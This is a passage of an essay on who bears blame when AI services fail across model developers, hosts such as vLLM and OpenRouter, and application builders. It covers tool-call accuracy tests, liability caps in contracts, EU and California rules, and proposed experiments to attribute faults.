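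vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's results from an earlier version of Moonshot's tests, which check whether a model can call tools, such as a search engine, in the correct format. Moonshot's own service made 1,286 calls without a formatting error. The same model running on vLLM, free software that many hosts use to run models, made 218 such calls when it should have made over 1,200.

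Both Moonshot's conversation template and vLLM contributed to the failures. The template did not explicitly declare one setting, and vLLM dropped undeclared settings for security reasons, so the model never received the signal to start its reply. The template also mishandled empty messages, and vLLM rejected calls with slightly unusual labels. After Moonshot corrected its template, about 1,000 of 1,325 calls succeeded.

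Blame for many of the remaining failures is even harder to assign. The model sometimes called tools that the request had not offered, which is a flaw in the model. But Moonshot's own service blocks such calls, so its customers never see them. A customer of another host could fairly blame the developer for the flaw or the host for not blocking the calls.

Moonshot AI competes with the hosts it tests, so its tests are also advertising. Its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* points readers to an independent evaluation that favours Moonshot's official service.

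### Buyers who keep records

Optimists reply that large customers and intermediaries, unlike the accountancy firm, can log every request, compare suppliers and negotiate contracts with the companies at each layer. rentierdigital's *Claude Code Was Broken for 6 Weeks* describes how an AI director at the chip maker AMD analysed 6,852 Claude Code sessions and filed the results on 2 April 2026, three weeks before Anthropic published its explanation. Anthropic reversed the first change on 7 April and fixed the memory bug on 10 April. It was already investigating and credits feedback from users generally, so it is unclear how much AMD's analysis contributed.

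The best evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to competing hosts. It checks whether each tool call is valid, names an existing tool and has the right structure. In March 2026 it began to send requests for some models away from hosts that performed unusually badly. Oliva (2026) reports in *Auto Exacto* that the error rate fell by 88% for one model and 80% for another, from roughly 8% to about 1%. OpenRouter acts like Tirole's car manufacturer because it can see which host failed, so customers don't need to.

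OpenRouter's staff do not think the hosts were cheating. Oliva blames compression less often than the software that reads tool calls. Clark (2025), in *Provider Variance*, says that no host on the marketplace is believed to have lowered quality on purpose and that hosts usually improve in the weeks after a model's launch. OpenRouter is not a neutral judge of the hosts' motives, since it depends on them for business and planned to share its test results with them privately first. But if most faults are accidents, hosts have a reason to fix them as soon as somebody points them out, as Azure did.

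All of this evidence concerns failures that a computer can recognise, such as a malformed tool call or a wrong answer in mathematics. OpenRouter's checks would pass an invented tax rule if it arrived in the right format. The accountancy firm also depends on its application builder to compare hosts, and may not learn that the builder has switched.

### What contracts and laws require

The firm could hold the application builder responsible for every failure and let it recover the money from its suppliers, but liability caps limit how much each can recover. Suppose the builder has 100 customers that each pay $19,200 a year, and it spends a quarter of that revenue on its host. Both contracts cap liability at twelve months' fees, as OpenAI's standard contract does. If a fault at the host seriously harms all 100 customers, the builder could owe $1.92 million and recover at most $480,000, a quarter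 of what it owes for the host's fault. Developers' copyright indemnities don't cover this kind of failure. An open-weight developer usually owes nothing, because it releases its model "as is" under a licence such as Apache 2.0, which covers gpt-oss-120b.

Recent laws mostly require companies to share information or bar certain legal defenses. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to tell companies that build on them what the models can and cannot do. Under the same Act, a company that puts its own name on another company's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that another company in the supply chain was at fault.

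The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. The companies, which have the logs, must then divide the cost among themselves. But the directive covers only injuries to people, damage to their property and the loss of their personal data, so the accountancy firm could not use it to recover money lost through bad tax advice.

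### Experiments that would assign the blame

Researchers could measure each layer's share of failures by changing one layer at a time. With two models, two hosts and two applications, they could run the same few thousand tasks through all eight combinations. If failures rise with one host, whatever the model and application, that host is responsible. If they rise only when a certain model is paired with a certain host, as with Kimi and vLLM, the two companies have to fix the problem together.

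Hosts could also prove that they ran the model they promised. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) checks a small random share of requests with cryptographic proofs, which slows the service by less than 1%. The method is meant to expose substituted models, excessive compression and inflated bills. Customers who demanded such proofs could rule out those causes and look for the fault elsewhere.

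Finding out whom customers blame would be harder, but some companies already have the data. OpenRouter lets customers exclude a host, so it could check whether they exclude the right one after a known fault. The 2025 faults in Anthropic's own service offer another test, because the same model was working almost normally at Amazon. Customers who blamed the host would have kept Claude and moved to Amazon's service, while those who blamed the model would have gone to OpenAI or Google.
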